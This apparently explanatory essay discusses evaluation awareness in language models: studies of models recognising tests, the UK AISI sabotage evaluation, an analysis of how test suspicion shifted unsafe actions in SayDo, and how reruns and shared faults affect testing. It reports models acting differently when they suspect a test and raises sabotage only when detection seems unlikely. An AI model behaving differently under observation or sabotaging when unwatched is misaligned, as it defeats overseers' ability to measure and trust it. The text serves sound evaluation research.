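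Counting how often models say they are being tested can miss many cases in which they recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. They found one in every model, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of test questions showed no sign of awareness. The pattern also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. It may partly reflect differences in wording between tests and ordinary chat, so it does not prove that the models silently recognised a test each time.

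Another approach is to ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming the model answers honestly.

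They also found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they compared, even after they regenerated up to nine of the most recent messages. A replayed conversation can therefore keep traces of the model that originally took part in it. This may matter less when a developer replays conversations from its own previous model.

Staged emergencies are harder to disguise as real use than ordinary tasks are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. The team built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant's working environment. When the team ran ordinary tasks in it, the best model could tell them from real use only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the models could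 recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they caution that a model might commit it only when it is confident of escaping detection. They think models may unavoidably recognize some tests, because models probably do not work yet in the dangerous situations being tested. They add that the same situation in real use might raise the same suspicion, in which case the test would still be representative. However, a model could then treat a real emergency as an exercise.

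In SayDo, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. It is hard to tell whether suspicion caused the difference, but the result fits the idea that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Alt warns that simulated tests might therefore underestimate the danger in real use.

However, the comparison mixes the six versions of the tasks. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 61 per cent of the episodes with a written question about an imagined robot, where it almost never acted unsafely, and in 29 per cent of those with the simulated arm, where it usually did. If suspicion had no effect and the model acted unsafely at its usual rate in each version, the rates of unsafe action would be about 28 per cent with suspicion and 37 per cent without it, so the mix of versions explains nearly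 two-thirds of the observed gap.

The rest may have other causes. A blatant hazard could lead the model both to suspect a test and to refuse, even if the suspicion had no effect on the refusal. Suspicion can also lead a model to go ahead. In one run of the buffer task, DeepSeek's model identified the situation as a test, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. They could do this by randomly adding or removing clues, or by altering the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering internal activity changed safety-relevant behaviour. Evaluation awareness can therefore affect results, but those experiments do not show how much it affected SayDo's.

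### Testing a model and testing a person

A model is in some ways a much better test subject than a doctor, because testers can reset it, change one detail and run the same emergency again. Alt used this method to compare six ways of presenting the same hazard. The same comparison would be impossible with an anaesthetist, who would remember the earlier versions.

Rerunning a scenario thousands of times is less useful than it sounds, though. If a test has *n* scenarios with *m* runs each, and the results of two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth about as much as this number of independent runs:

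$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Dent's results for Opus 4.6 imply a correlation of about 0.57 between runs of the same task. The 585 runs (195 tasks, three times each) therefore give about as much information as 274 independent runs. Running each task a thousand times would raise this only to about 342. The correlation is high partly because Dent used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, but the remedy is still to write more scenarios, as it is for doctors.

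Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose an unusual form of an emergency affects 50 patients a year. If one anaesthetist in five would mishandle it, about ten of those patients will receive poor care. If every hospital uses the same model and that model mishandles it, all 50 will receive poor care. When American specialists performed unsatisfactorily, a second anaesthetist rescued the situation about a third of the time, but a second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake as the first.

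A developer that finds a fault in a model can correct every copy at once, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one. But retraining a model can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, while a doctor who learns a new drug dose otherwise stays largely the same. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests, preferably with new scenarios, because the model may have learned the published ones. Alt is preparing a private set of tasks for this reason.

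Even an unchanged model may behave differently with different tools, as DeepSeek's did in SayDo. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single release than between successive releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions while it was in use. A certificate would therefore have to name the instructions and tools as well as the model, much as a reactor operator's licence covers only one facility.
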